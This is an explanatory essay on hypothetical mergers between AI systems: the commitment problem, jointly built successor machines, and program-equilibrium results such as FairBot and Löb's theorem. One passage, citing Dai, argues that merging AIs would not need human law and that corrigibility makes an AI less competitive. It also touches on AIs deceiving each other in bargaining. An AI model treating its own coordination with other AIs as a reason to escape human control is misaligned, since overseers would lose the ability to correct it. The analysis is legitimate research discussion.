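# Can self-binding code or updateless reasoning solve the commitment problem in AI mergers?

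## What an AI merger is and why it has a commitment problem

In a hypothetical AI merger, also called a value handshake, two artificial intelligences with different goals replace themselves with one agent that holds the resources of both and pursues an agreed combination of their goals. The idea comes from speculation about very capable future systems that can inspect and rewrite their own programs. A merger could spare both sides a war, but one side may have to give up its resources before it can be sure that the other will do the same. The other may then do better by keeping what it has and seizing the rest. Political scientists call this a commitment problem, in which a deal that both sides prefer fails because one of them will later gain by breaking it and cannot credibly promise not to.

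### Two goals in one agent

A utility function assigns a number to every possible outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent prefers. An agent maximises expected utility if it always picks the action whose possible outcomes have the highest average utility, weighted by probability. For an AI that cares only about paperclips, the utility of an outcome could be the number of paperclips that exist in it.

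To combine two such agents, take their utility functions U_A and U_B, choose a weight w between 0 and 1, and build an agent that maximises

w × U_A + (1 − w) × U_B.

The weight sets how much each party's goal counts. *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (2017), which models two players who build a machine to act for both of them, traces the weighted sum to a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi. The paper also shows that a fixed weighted sum is not generally the best design when the players hold different beliefs about the world, because both could expect to do better under another design. This problem does not arise if the two AIs agree about the odds they face.

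The phrase "values handshake" appears in *The Demiurge's Older Brother* (2017), a short story on the psychiatrist Scott Alexander's blog, Slate Star Codex, in which two superintelligences each adopt the average of their two value systems. Alexander gave the fuller argument in *The Hour I First Believed* (2018), on the same blog. An AI that wants to turn the universe into paperclips meets an alien AI that wants thumbtacks. Both know that the paperclip AI has a 60% chance of winning a war between them. Instead of fighting, both overwrite their own programs with an agreed successor, which pursues paperclips and thumbtacks in a 60–40 mix.

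Alexander argues against war mostly because it is wasteful. Each side risks losing everything and has to use resources for weapons that it could have used for its goal. The winner may end up so weak that a third party can destroy it, and the loser may destroy as much as it can before it is defeated. A treaty that divides the universe would also avoid all of this, but Alexander gives two advantages of merging over a treaty. A merged agent acts as one in dealing with outsiders, and it can put each resource to its best use without trading.

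An example shows how much the second advantage could add. Suppose one asteroid can be made into 3 tonnes of paperclips or 1 tonne of thumbtacks, and another into 1 tonne of paperclips or 3 tonnes of thumbtacks. If each AI takes half of each asteroid and they never trade, each ends up with 2 tonnes of what it wants. A merged agent that weights both goals equally makes paperclips from the first asteroid and thumbtacks from the second, producing 3 tonnes of each.

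The parties to a truce also have to keep guarding it. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, points out that most formal models of war treat fighting as costly but arming as free. If arming is costly too, a state may prefer to attack now rather than pay for deterrence forever. Powell's example is President Eisenhower, who appears to have considered a preventive war against the Soviet Union in 1953 for roughly this reason. Merged AIs would avoid this expense because they would have no border between them to defend.

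A successor that gives paperclips a weight of 0.6 and thumbtacks a weight of 0.4 will not produce a 60–40 mix if resources can be turned into either equally well and each AI values every extra unit of its product as much as the last. The successor gets 0.6 for each unit of resource it uses on paperclips and 0.4 for each unit it uses on thumbtacks, so it makes only paperclips. The parties can avoid this by writing the shares of resources directly into the successor's goal, or by holding a lottery beforehand to decide whose goal it will serve.

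### What A and B stand to gain

Suppose two AIs, A and B, are competing for 100 units of resources. A war would destroy 20 units and leave the winner with the other 80. A would have a 60% chance of winning, so war is worth 0.6 × 80 = 48 units to A and 0.4 × 80 = 32 units to B. These values follow Powell's formulas for the value of war, p(1 − d) and (1 − p)(1 − d), where p is the first side's chance of winning and d is the fraction of the resources that fighting destroys.

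The example assumes that payoffs are linear in resources, meaning that an AI values its last unit as much as its first. Such an AI is indifferent between 60 units for certain and a 60% chance of 100. A reader of Alexander's story objected that agents like this have little reason to compromise, since they would take a 50.001% chance of the whole universe over a guaranteed half. That is right if fighting uses up no resources. Here it uses up 20 units, so a deal can give both AIs more than they would expect to get by fighting.

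*Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995), which shaped most later work on the subject, proves that in general, if war is costly, the prize is divisible and neither side is risk-seeking, there is a peaceful division that both sides prefer to fighting. In the example, A does better than war if it gets more than 48, and B does better if it gets more than 32, so both prefer any division that gives A between 48 and 68. If they split the saving of 20 equally, the merger gives A 58 and B 42. A truce on the same terms would be better than war for both only if each side lost less than 10 units guarding it.

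### Why the deal can still fail

Fearon finds two main reasons why rivals might fight even if a better deal always exists. The first is private information. Each side knows things about its own strength or resolve that the other does not, and has reason to bluff about them. The second is the commitment problem, which would remain even if neither side had secrets. Alexander suggests that superintelligences might foresee who would win a war and how, which would make fighting pointless. Such foresight would resolve the problem of private information but would not remove the incentive to cheat, which Alexander assumes away by supposing superintelligences "that trusted each other".

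Fearon's simplest illustration is a pair of gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but each would rather live in peace than face an open gunfight. Without a sheriff, neither can credibly promise to leave the other alone. The threat to stop cooperating next time, which is the usual remedy for cheating, does not help because the victim would be dead. An AI that has given up its resources in a failed merger is in much the same position.

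Fearon's discussion of concessions that shift future power is even closer to the case of a merger. In 1939 Stalin demanded some tiny islands in the Gulf of Finland. The Finns refused, largely because they believed he would use the advantage to press for more, and the Winter War followed. Both sides might have preferred a limited transfer of territory to that war, but the Soviet Union could not credibly promise to demand nothing more.

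Suppose the merger requires A to hand over its resources first, which cuts its chance of winning a war from 60% to 30%. B can then keep the agreement and receive 42, or attack with a 70% chance of winning and expect 0.7 × 80 = 56. B does better by attacking, which leaves A with an expected 0.3 × 80 = 24. A can foresee this, so it refuses to hand anything over. The two go to war, with expected payoffs of 48 for A and 32 for B, although both would have preferred the merger's 58 and 42.

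| Outcome | A expects | B expects | Units destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|
| War at the outset | 48 | 32 | 20 |
| Merger completed | 58 | 42 | 0 |
| A hands over first and B attacks | 24 | 56 | 20 |

The stretch of time in which B would gain by attacking is a defection window.

A can't rescue the deal by offering B a better share. Powell's main result is that bargaining breaks down when the shift in power is larger than the surplus, meaning the amount the two sides save by not fighting. Here the handover moves 24 units of war value from A to B, and the surplus is only 20. After the handover B will accept no less than 56, which leaves at most 44 for A, but A can get 48 by fighting at the start, so no division of the 100 units satisfies both. If the handover had cut A's odds of winning only to 40%, B could have got 48 by fighting, and an even split would have held. Some division works as long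 as A's odds after the handover are at least 35%.

B may not even need to attack. Fearon stresses that a declining state goes to war less because it fears a future attack than because it fears the peace it will have to accept once its rival is stronger. B could likewise wait for the handover and then reopen negotiations. A would then expect only 24 from a war, so B could demand that the successor give it as much as 76, and A would have little choice but to agree.

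One response is to make the transfers small. Powell describes a later result of Fearon's, in which two states bargain over territory that is itself a source of strength. If each small concession changes the odds of winning a war only slightly, they never fight. But the side making the concessions ends up no better off than if it had fought at the beginning, because its rival keeps demanding more until it has only that much left. A would then get 48 from peace rather than the promised 58. The model also assumes that both states benefit from their land throughout, which may not be true of two AIs that are dismantling themselves.

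Matched transfers look more promising. If B gave up resources at the same pace as A, the odds would stay at 60% and the temptation would never arise. Fearon notes that rising states in classical European diplomacy sometimes allowed their rivals compensating gains for this reason. This works only if the sources of power can be transferred reliably, which for AIs means knowing what the other side has really given up and whether it may have hidden copies or reserves.

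Others have since applied this framework to AI, though mostly to conflict between AIs and people. Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, argues that rapid jumps in AI capability would make it hard for the two to strike credible bargains, and *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) derives a commitment problem from the AI's growing power. In both cases, power shifts because one party is getting more capable. In a merger, carrying out the agreement itself shifts the power. Powell's condition covers both situations, because the reason A's odds have fallen doesn't affect its calculation.

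### Other ways for AIs to end up fighting

Commitment problems are only one cause of conflict, and solving them would leave the others in place. The most careful list of causes for advanced AIs is in Clifton's essay *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, which asks why rational agents would ever reach an outcome when they all prefer another available one. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, AI with broadly human abilities or better. The essay is part of *When does technical work to reduce AGI conflict make a difference?* (Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni, 2022), a series from the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that studies conflict between AI systems.

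The first cause is private information, as in Fearon. Suppose that A's true chance of winning is 80% but B believes it is 60%. War is then worth 64 to A, so A will reject B's offer of 58, even though B considers it generous. The second cause is inability to commit. The third is miscoordination, and its most dangerous form is a clash of commitments. A might bind itself to accept no less than 65 while B, unaware of this, binds itself to accept no less than 45. Either demand could have been met on its own, but together they total 110 units when only 100 are available, so the two AIs keep their commitments and fight.

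Clifton adds that some agents may not find conflict costly. A purely spiteful agent counts the other's losses as its own gains, and an unforgiving one would rather punish forever than settle for less than it wants. Clifton thinks these extremes are unlikely, but milder versions still shrink the range of deals an agent prefers to fighting.

Powell argues that indivisible goods, which Clifton's full taxonomy lists as a further cause when the parties have no way to randomise, are really a commitment problem. Two states that both want a holy site could draw lots for it and avoid the losses of a war, but the loser would have no reason to accept the result. A merger by lottery has the same problem. If A and B draw lots at 58–42 odds to decide whose goal the successor will serve, and B loses, the agreement gives B nothing, while a war is still worth 32 to B.

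Clifton sees the value handshake as a real reason for optimism, since AIs could commit to a treaty by building a successor whose goal is to carry it out, and could let each other inspect copies of themselves. He then gives several reasons this might not happen. AIs might be able to start a destructive war well before they can design a successor or examine a rival's workings. Even those with the skill might not dare to use it if building a more transparent successor takes so long that a rival gets ahead. Some agents may also be too complex for anyone to verify, so that the only way to learn how willing they are to fight is to run resource-intensive simulations of them. Partial progress could also make things worse, because agents whose commitments are somewhat more credible might make more threats and have to carry some of them out.

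### Choosing a deal and keeping it

A merger requires both bargaining, which settles what deal the parties make, and enforcement, which settles whether they keep it. The figures of 58 and 42 come from a simple convention of splitting the saving equally, but A and B might instead choose 50 and 50 or 65 and 35. If A insists on 65 and B on 45, bargaining fails, and even perfect enforcement can't help because their demands total more than 100. If they agree on 58 and 42 but A is then afraid to hand over its resources, bargaining has succeeded but enforcement has failed.

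The two are not fully independent, since B might reopen the negotiations. Still, the main proposals for making mergers safe are about enforcement, so the fairest way to judge them is to assume the parties have reached a deal and ask whether it would hold.

There are three positions on that question. The first is that verified code removes the problem. An AI could change its own program so that it will keep the agreement even when breaking it would pay. Alternatively, the two AIs could build their successor together, each watching to make sure that it runs exactly the agreed code, which the cryptographer Wei Dai called secure joint construction. The second position relies on updateless agents, which follow the policy that looked best before they received their information, even if another act now looks better. Before any handover, B's best policy is to settle for 42, because if A expects B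 to grab 56, there will be no handover and B will get 32. The third position is that both proposals only move the problem to the moment when an AI binds itself, to whether anyone can confirm that it has done so, or to a disagreement about which policy looked best in advance.

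## The case for binding through jointly built code

The case for verified code began with a comparison between AIs and companies. Dai (2008), in *trade or merge?*, a post to the futurist mailing list SL4, points out that two corporations that want to cooperate can either trade or merge. If they trade, they have to haggle over terms and enforce contracts, and they miss some good deals because neither knows everything the other knows. A merger avoids some of these costs but increases agency costs, which arise because the managers and employees who act for the owners may care more about their own careers than about the company's profits, and so have to be supervised.

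A merged AI would not need supervision, because its only goal would be the one its founders agreed to give it. The founders would only have to check that goal once, while building the AI.

Suppose A and B sign a treaty instead, and each spends 1 unit of resources a year making sure the other keeps to it. In ten years they will have used up the 20 units they saved by not fighting. If they merge, and each spends 3 units supervising the construction, A ends up with 55 and B with 39, more than the 48 and 32 they could expect from war.

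Dai also thought that checking a new machine would be much easier than proving what code an existing AI is running. If B sends A a file that it says is its program, A can't tell whether B really runs it. B's hardware might be running something else, or the program might be one part of a larger system that can overrule it. A machine that A and B assemble from parts they have both inspected has no previous owner who could have hidden anything in it.

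If some minds can't merge physically but can modify themselves, a group of them could agree that each will rewrite itself to pursue the same combined goal. Dai expected this to work as well as merging, provided that someone, such as a trusted third party, could verify and enforce the agreement. Groups could then combine into larger groups, but when only two are left, Dai asks, "who will act as the trusted third party?" A and B are in this position from the start. This is less of a problem if they build a third AI together, because each can do its own checking. Dai thought that a society of AIs able to build others jointly in this way might merge into a single agent with no rivals.

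### Rebuilding an AI while its rival watches

Tim Freeman, another contributor to the mailing list, proposed a way for an AI to prove what code it runs. Suppose A wants to convince B that it runs a program S. A and B jointly monitor a manufacturing process that makes a new machine, A′, and both see that A′ will run S. A then gives all its resources to A′ and shuts down. B doesn't need to know what was going on inside the old A, because the old A no longer controls anything.

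B could use the same procedure to prove that it will settle for 42. While A watches, B would rebuild itself as a machine whose program completes the merger even when an attack would yield 56.

In 2009 Dai noticed that two AIs could merge in the same way if they changed one step. A and B first exchange proposals until they agree on a program for their successor. They build the successor together, each monitoring the work to make sure it runs the agreed program. Then both, not just A, transfer their resources to it and shut down. Dai called the technology they would need "secure joint construction". He compared the result to two people who program a robot together, give it everything they own, and die.

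Vladimir Slepnev asked Dai for a version of the idea precise enough to program. Dai responded with an imaginary construction service. Each player sends the service a program, and the service builds one machine for each distinct program, so two players who send the same program share a machine. Each player can then transfer its resources to its machine, which makes that player's moves from then on. Finally, the machines and any players who kept their resources play a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect.

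In Dai's solution, both players send the same program and transfer their resources. The program cooperates if both have made the transfer and otherwise defects. Neither player can gain by deviating alone.

For A and B, the program might divide the resources 58–42 if both have transferred them and, if only one has, fight for that one. If B sends a different program, no joint machine is built, and B expects 32 from the war that follows. If B sends the agreed program but keeps its resources, it has to fight a machine that holds everything A had. B again expects 32, provided that A's resources lose none of their strength in the transfer. B gets 42 if it keeps the agreement, so it has no reason to cheat. In the original example, B was tempted to cheat because A became weaker by going first and nothing fought on A's behalf.

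Dai also conjectured that merging allows exactly the same deals as reading each other's code. He preferred to think about mergers because they are simpler. Two separate machines that cooperate by running the same program need some way to recognise each other and keep their decisions consistent, while a single machine does not.

### A substitute for courts

Companies can rely on contracts because a court can force them to pay. A and B have no court above them, so Dai wanted joint construction to enforce their agreement instead. He assumed that the AIs had some way to agree on terms. He also openly assumed that the construction technology existed, and his claim was about what AIs could do with it.

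Dai argued that secure joint construction would justify using cooperative rather than non-cooperative game theory for most dealings between AIs. Non-cooperative game theory assumes that players can break their word, so an agreement lasts only if each player wants to keep it when the time comes. Cooperative game theory assumes that agreements are binding and studies which ones the players would make.

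This also changed Dai's view of how to set the terms of a merger. He had first suggested that the AIs design their successor by a general rule for combining their beliefs and goals, but later decided that cooperative game theory was a better guide, because a general rule may not give each AI enough reason to join. For example, a rule that always splits resources equally would give A 50 units, slightly more than the 48 it expects from war. If A's chance of winning were 70% instead of 60%, it would expect 56 units from war and refuse to merge.

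Dai (2008) also observed, in *Bayesian rationality vs. voluntary mergers*, that two rational AIs may be willing to merge only into a successor that is not rational by the usual definition. Suppose A and B both want an object that they can't divide, and each will join only if it has at least a 40% chance of getting it. A successor that maximises a weighted sum of their goals will give the object to the party with the larger weight, so the other party will not join. Both would accept a successor that tosses a coin. But unless the weights are exactly equal, a successor that maximises expected utility would not toss one, because it would prefer to give the object to the party with the larger weight.

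Slepnev later suggested a way around this. The AIs would bargain over a lottery between different sets of weights, and a single draw would decide which set the successor uses. After the draw, the successor would be an ordinary maximiser. Joint construction could also make such a lottery enforceable, because the successor could make the draw after A and B have handed over everything and shut down, when neither could contest the result. If they drew lots before handing over their resources, the loser could still choose to fight.

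### Slepnev's four steps

In 2017 Slepnev defended mergers against a critic who thought that any two sufficiently advanced AIs would end up at war. The critic's reason was that an AI could fake any source code it showed to a rival, so neither side could ever stop suspecting the other. Slepnev replied that war wastes resources and that sufficiently rational AIs would find a way to avoid the waste. He imagined a merger in four steps:

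1. The AIs bargain about the design of a joint AI, using any means of communication.
2. They build it in a place that both of them monitor.
3. They gradually transfer all their resources to it.
4. Both original AIs shut down, and the joint AI pursues their combined goals.

Slepnev claimed that neither AI has to prove it is rational for this to work, because they can design the process so that any deviation helps the other side. If B only promised to behave well, A would need to know whether B was honest, how it made decisions, and what it secretly wanted. In a joint construction, A needs to know only what the new machine will do and whether B's resources have arrived. B could be as treacherous as the critic feared and still go through with the merger, because it would lose more than it gained by betraying A.

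The method might also help with private information, the other main cause of war in Fearon's account. If A has a secret weapon, it may not want to reveal it during negotiations, because B could then prepare a defence. Slepnev suggested that B could commit in advance to give A a larger share if A's evidence checks out, for instance by letting A watch it build a successor that contains this commitment.

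If A's true chance of winning is 80%, not the 60% B believes, an equal split of the saving gives A 74 and B 26. The successor's program could award 58–42 by default and 74–26 if A proves its strength. B should accept this, because if A really is that strong, B can expect only 16 from fighting. If the successor examines the evidence only after both sides have handed over their resources, B cannot exploit what A reveals. Another participant objected that A reveals something just by telling B that it has a hidden advantage. Slepnev agreed that bargaining between AIs was very hard and would probably involve deception, but he expected AIs to find some alternative to war.

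### AIs that would not need law

By 2019 Dai was more concerned with what would follow if AIs could merge than with how they might do it. In *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost*, Dai (2019) replies to an argument by the economist Robin Hanson. Hanson had compared a future full of very capable robots to a foreign country where people might retire. Retirees have few skills to offer, so they mostly need the locals to obey the law and respect their property. If robots keep the peace among themselves with the same laws that protect people, people could live well for a long time without sharing the robots' values. Hanson concluded that it was worth trying to make today's legal institutions last into the age of AI.

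Hanson's plan relies on robots needing the law for their own dealings, so that people benefit from a system that the robots would maintain anyway. Dai objected that AIs that can easily merge by combining their utility functions would have no use for laws among themselves. Dai therefore thought that efforts to preserve legal institutions for people's benefit would probably be futile, to the extent that AIs turn out to have this ability.

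A corrigible AI lets people shut it down or change how it works. Dai also concluded that such an AI seemingly could not merge with one that was not corrigible, or that was corrigible in a different way, because their successor could not both accept human control and be free of it. If merging gives AIs a large advantage, a safety method that prevents it makes an AI less competitive.

The advantage could be large because coordination costs limit the size of human organisations. Dai (2019), in *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale*, returns to the agency costs discussed in the 2008 post. A company's coordination costs grow faster than its workforce, so expanding eventually stops being worthwhile. AGI would weaken that limit, which would benefit larger organisations. An AI that refused to merge might then have to compete with a coalition that acted as a single agent and was far larger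 than any human company.

### Why software might bind itself where people cannot

People sometimes bind themselves, usually by changing their circumstances. The standard example comes from the game of chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly throws the steering wheel out of the window can no longer swerve, so the other driver has to. Leskelä, in *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios*, a survey of ways AIs might make credible commitments, points out that many commitments depend on special circumstances like these. It is safer to lend an expensive camera to a sibling than to a stranger, because siblings will keep seeing each other, but that doesn't help someone who has to deal with strangers. Leskelä would like a mechanism that works for a wide range of agreements, though she doubts that any of the candidates she considers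 clearly does.

States have even fewer options. A government can sign a treaty, but that government and its successors will later decide whether to keep it.

An AI that can rewrite itself can change whatever will make the later decision, an option that people and states lack. A person in B's place could resolve not to attack after the handover but could still reconsider when the time came. B could replace its program with one that completes the merger without considering an attack. B would then give up the chance of 56, but it never really had that chance, because A would not have gone first with the old B.

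Joint construction removes the temptation in a different way. Once B has shut down, it can no longer gain from an attack. The successor has no motive to break the agreement, because its only goal is the combination of goals the parties agreed on. The deal can be as complicated as the parties like, as long as they can write it into a program.

AIs may need most of the skills for a merger anyway, to improve themselves. Slepnev argued in 2017 that an AI deciding whether to replace itself with an improved version faces much the same question as an AI deciding whether to cooperate with a rival. In both cases, it must be confident that a program as complex as its own will serve its goals. A good theory of cooperation between AIs would therefore also explain how an AI can safely modify itself. Slepnev inferred that neither problem could be much easier than the other. But it also follows that AIs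 that can reliably improve themselves would already know much of what they need for a merger.

The early proposals assumed that advanced AIs would have fairly elegant designs, with goals written down in a compact form such as a utility function. Leskelä thinks this fits poorly with how AI has developed, since training produces large, messy systems that nobody designed in detail. But she thinks the proposals could become relevant later. AIs that understood intelligence better than human researchers might redesign themselves to be easier to read, partly because other AIs would then be willing to make more deals with them. In that case, the first very capable AIs would be bad at making commitments, but later ones would become good at it.

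Leskelä also describes how several AIs of similar ability that could not read each other might together build a much more powerful arbitrator, whose only job would be to check whether each of them means to keep its commitments. Because all of them would watch the construction, each could be fairly confident that no other had secretly biased the result. The last two groups in Dai's 2008 scenario might solve their problem this way, by building the third party they lack. The arbitrator would take a lot of resources, though, and would be worth building only if the deals it made possible gained more than it used. For A and B, the limit on those resources is the 20 units that a war would destroy.

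### What the case assumes

The argument for joint construction depends on the following assumptions:

- A and B have already agreed on terms, or have some way to do so without fighting.
- They can write their goals and the terms of the deal into a program that both of them understand well enough to predict what it will do.
- They can both watch the whole construction closely, even if they start out far apart, and neither is so much more capable that it could tamper with the machine unnoticed.
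- Everything that gives an AI power can be transferred, including things that are hard to divide, such as legal privileges and obligations to others.
- Each side can tell when the other has transferred everything and has kept no hidden copies or reserves.
- Neither side can gain by attacking while the construction or the transfer is under way.
- The agreed program stays in force afterwards, and the successor neither changes it nor finds a way around it.
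- Neither AI objects to shutting down and letting a successor take its place.
- The whole process costs less than the war it prevents, and the AIs are able to carry it out before one of them decides to fight.

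## What game theory proves about agents that read each other's code

Dai's construction service resembles a game that economists and computer scientists had studied since the 1980s, in which players submit programs to act for them and each program can read the other. Theorems about this game are the strongest support for the idea that verified code could secure a merger. They show that programs can cooperate in a single encounter where ordinary players would betray each other, and they identify the deals such programs can sustain.

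### The merger as a prisoner's dilemma

Dai's game ends in a prisoner's dilemma, in which a player gets T (the temptation) for defecting against a cooperator, R (the reward) if both cooperate, P (the punishment) if both defect, and S (the sucker's payoff) for cooperating with a defector, where T > R > P > S. Because T is more than R and P is more than S, each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, so both get P although both would prefer R. Mutual defection is the dilemma's only Nash equilibrium, meaning the only pair of choices where neither player can gain by changing only its own choice.

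Suppose A and B must each decide, without seeing the other's decision, whether to hand over their resources or keep them and attack. Suppose also that either one would lose the same amount of fighting strength by handing over alone. If only B hands over, A's chance of winning a war rises from 60% to 90%, so A expects 0.9 × 80 = 72 and B expects 8. The other payoffs are the same as in the original example.

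| | B hands over | B keeps and attacks |
|---|---|---|
| A hands over | A 58, B 42 | A 24, B 56 |
| A keeps and attacks | A 72, B 8 | A 48, B 32 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma for both of them, and it ends in war.

### Programs that recognise a copy

Now suppose that A submits a program p and B submits a program q. Each program receives the other's text as input and outputs a move. A's move is p(q), the output of p after reading q, and B's move is q(p). These moves determine the payoffs in the usual way. The pair (p, q) is a program equilibrium if neither A nor B can get a higher payoff by replacing only its own program.

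The computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz introduced the term in 2004. His main example, which others had discovered in the 1980s, is a program that compares the other program's text with its own, cooperates if the two are identical, and otherwise defects. (Programmers have a standard trick, called quining, for writing a program that can reproduce its own text.) If A and B both submit this program, neither can gain by switching:

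1. Each program finds that the texts match, so both hand over. A gets 58 and B gets 42.
2. If B submits any other program, A's program finds a mismatch and keeps A's resources.
3. B's new program can then hand over, which leaves B with 8, or fight, which gives B 32. Both are less than 42.
4. In the same way, A would get 24 or 48 by switching, and both are less than 58.

B could get 56 only if A handed over and B did not. That cannot happen, because A's program hands over only to an exact copy of itself, and an exact copy makes the same move.

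This solution is fragile because it depends on the program's exact text. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, call the program CliqueBot and point out that two CliqueBots written with slightly different conventions would defect against each other, even though both were written for the same purpose. A programmer could add a list of acceptable partners, but someone would have to work out in advance which programs belong on it.

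This matters less for a merger than for strangers, because A and B have to negotiate anyway and can agree on one exact text while they do, as the players in Dai's game did. It matters more if they want to remain separate agents with different designs, because each then has to recognise a cooperative program that looks nothing like its own.

### Programs that look for a proof

If each program tries to predict the other by running it, A's program runs B's, which runs A's, and so on without end. Barasz and colleagues avoid this regress with FairBot, a program that cooperates if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects.

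No program can exploit FairBot, because it cooperates only after finding a proof that the other program cooperates, and a sound proof system proves only true statements. The outcome is much less obvious when two FairBots meet. Each cooperates if it can prove that the other does, so mutual cooperation and mutual defection both look consistent.

The answer comes from a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. It concerns formal systems, which are sets of axioms and rules for proving statements. Löb showed that if a system can prove "if S is provable, then S is true" for some statement S, it can also prove S.

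Let X be the statement that the first FairBot cooperates with the second, and Y the statement that the second cooperates with the first. The argument then goes as follows:

1. By the second FairBot's code, if X is provable, then Y is true. By the first FairBot's code, if Y is provable, then X is true.
2. So if X and Y are both provable, both are true.
3. A proof of "X and Y" contains a proof of each.
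4. So if "X and Y" is provable, it is true, and the system can prove this by following the steps above.
5. By Löb's theorem, the system can therefore prove "X and Y". Each FairBot finds the proof it is looking for, and both cooperate.

The argument depends only on what the programs do, so the two FairBots can be written in different languages. They can even use different formal systems, within limits.

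FairBot also cooperates with a program that cooperates unconditionally, which Barasz and colleagues consider a waste. Their PrudentBot cooperates only if it can also prove that the other program would defect against an unconditional defector. If B bound itself to hand over its resources no matter what A did, a PrudentBot acting for A would keep A's resources and expect 72, leaving B with 8. An AI that wants to make itself trustworthy should therefore make its commitment conditional.

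FairBot as described has unlimited time to look for proofs, which no real program has. In *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022) study programs that give up after checking every proof of up to k characters. Their version of FairBot is DUPOC, short for "defect unless proof of cooperation". They show that two DUPOCs cooperate if k is large enough, using a bounded form of Löb's theorem that Critch had proved earlier.

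Critch and colleagues asked about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty what would happen, and around 95% wrongly guessed that the search would run out and the programs would defect. Each program seems to need to prove that the other proves that the first proves something, and so on, which no finite proof could do.

The proof avoids this with a sentence that refers to itself: "If the agents verify this sentence, they will cooperate." If they verify it, they can also verify that they will cooperate, and that makes them cooperate. So the sentence is true, and the reasoning that shows it is short enough to count as a verification, which the agents find and act on by cooperating.

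The same logic can also produce defection. CUPOD, short for "cooperate unless proof of defection", searches for a proof, up to a set length, that its opponent will defect, and cooperates if it finds none. With a limit of 10 characters, it cooperates even with an unconditional defector, because any proof that the defector will defect is too long. With a large limit, two CUPODs find a self-fulfilling proof that they will both defect. So two AIs that trust each other by default could end up at war after reading each other's code, while two that demand proof of cooperation would merge.

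An exhaustive search would be too slow to be practical, because its running time grows exponentially with the length of the proof. Critch and colleagues note that the search ends almost at once if the program tries the right proof first. A and B could work out the proof during negotiations and attach it to their programs.

A harder problem is that some programs are difficult to prove anything about. DUPOC will not cooperate with code it can't analyse, even if that code would have cooperated. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) warns that it may be impossible to prove what a large neural network will do. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar point about agents trained by reinforcement learning, whose behaviour depends on millions of numbers with no readable structure.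 The proof-based results apply most directly to AIs that have already redesigned themselves to be easy to read.

### Programs that run each other

Two programs can also avoid simulating each other forever by a simpler method that needs no proofs. Each program cooperates outright with some small probability ε and otherwise runs the other program and copies its move. Each simulation may start another, but eventually one program cooperates without running another simulation, and all the others copy it. With ε at 5%, the chain is 20 programs long on average.

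The probability ε that the program cooperates without looking can't be too high, because an unconditional defector benefits whenever it does. If A used such a program and B always attacked, B would expect 56ε + 32(1 − ε). When ε is above about 42%, this is more than the 42 B would get by cooperating. Below that, B does best to cooperate.

*A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) proves that this program cooperates with FairBot and, if ε is small enough, with PrudentBot. AIs could therefore arrive at different methods and still cooperate. CliqueBot cooperates with none of these programs.

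Simulation works on opaque programs as long as one can run them. But with three or more players, each simulation may start several others, so the process might never end. Cooper and colleagues solve this by giving all the programs a shared source of random numbers. They also prove that without one, simulation can't sustain every deal that text-matching programs can.

### Which deals can last

Tennenholtz proved a general result about those deals, known as a folk theorem after similar results for repeated games. A player's security level is the lowest payoff the others can hold it to when it makes its best reply. Program equilibria can produce exactly the outcomes that the players could reach by acting independently and that give each player at least its security level.

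In the example, the worst either side can do to the other is fight, so the security levels are 48 for A and 32 for B. If the programs can choose how to divide the resources as well as whether to merge, they can sustain any division that gives A between 48 and 68. These are all the divisions that both sides prefer to war, plus the two end points, where one side is indifferent. So programs that read each other's code can enforce any peaceful deal that A and B might reasonably make.

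The theorem also covers many outcomes that the AIs would not want. Two programs that always fight are in equilibrium, since neither AI can gain by stopping alone. Two programs that merge only after destroying 15 units of resources are also in equilibrium, if this leaves A with 50 and B with 35.

Harsher threats make even worse outcomes possible. If A could destroy so much that B would get at most 10 whatever B did, B's security level would fall to 10. A deal that gave A 89 and B 11 would then be an equilibrium, even though B would expect 32 from an ordinary war. A's program would offer those terms and carry out the threat if B's program did not match.

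The theorem also gives no way to choose between equilibria, so A and B still have to settle the terms by bargaining.

### Is merging as powerful as reading code?

Dai had conjectured that agents can reach the same deals by reading each other's code as by merging. Slepnev and Benja Fallenstein, another contributor to the discussion, proved this for two players.

Fallenstein first modeled merging as a game. Each player names its own fallback strategy and a joint plan that specifies a move for both players. If the plans match, the players carry out that plan. Otherwise, each follows its fallback. In the rival game, each player submits a program that reads the other's program and then chooses a move.

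Slepnev saw that security levels connect the two games. No equilibrium of either game can give a player less than its security level, because the player could switch to a strategy that guarantees that much. Any joint plan that gives each player at least that much can be an equilibrium outcome in both games. In the merger game, both players name the plan, and each chooses a fallback that holds the other to its security level. In the program game, they submit matching programs that carry out the plan and punish a player who submits a different program.

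Fallenstein then found that players who choose their programs at random can coordinate in ways the original merger game did not allow, because its players could randomise only separately. Suppose A and B want to draw lots for an indivisible prize and give A a 58% chance of winning. Each puts a random number from 0 to 99 in its program. The programs add the two numbers, keep the last two digits, and award the prize to A if the result is below 58. If either player picks its number at random, every result is equally likely whatever the other picks, so neither can rig the draw.

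Fallenstein suggested letting the joint plan be a lottery over outcomes. Slepnev proved that the two games then sustain the same set of deals. Dai accepted the change because a joint machine can draw lots.

Dai also noticed that the trick with the numbers works only if both players submit their programs at the same time. Otherwise the second player can read the first player's number and choose one that wins. Separate programs would need cryptography to prevent this, so a merger is simpler in this respect too.

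### Checking the theory by computer

Results like these are easy to get wrong by hand. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) rebuilds the theory of proof-searching programs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. The researchers designed the definitions and theorems, and AI agents wrote most of the roughly 159,000 lines of code in about two months.

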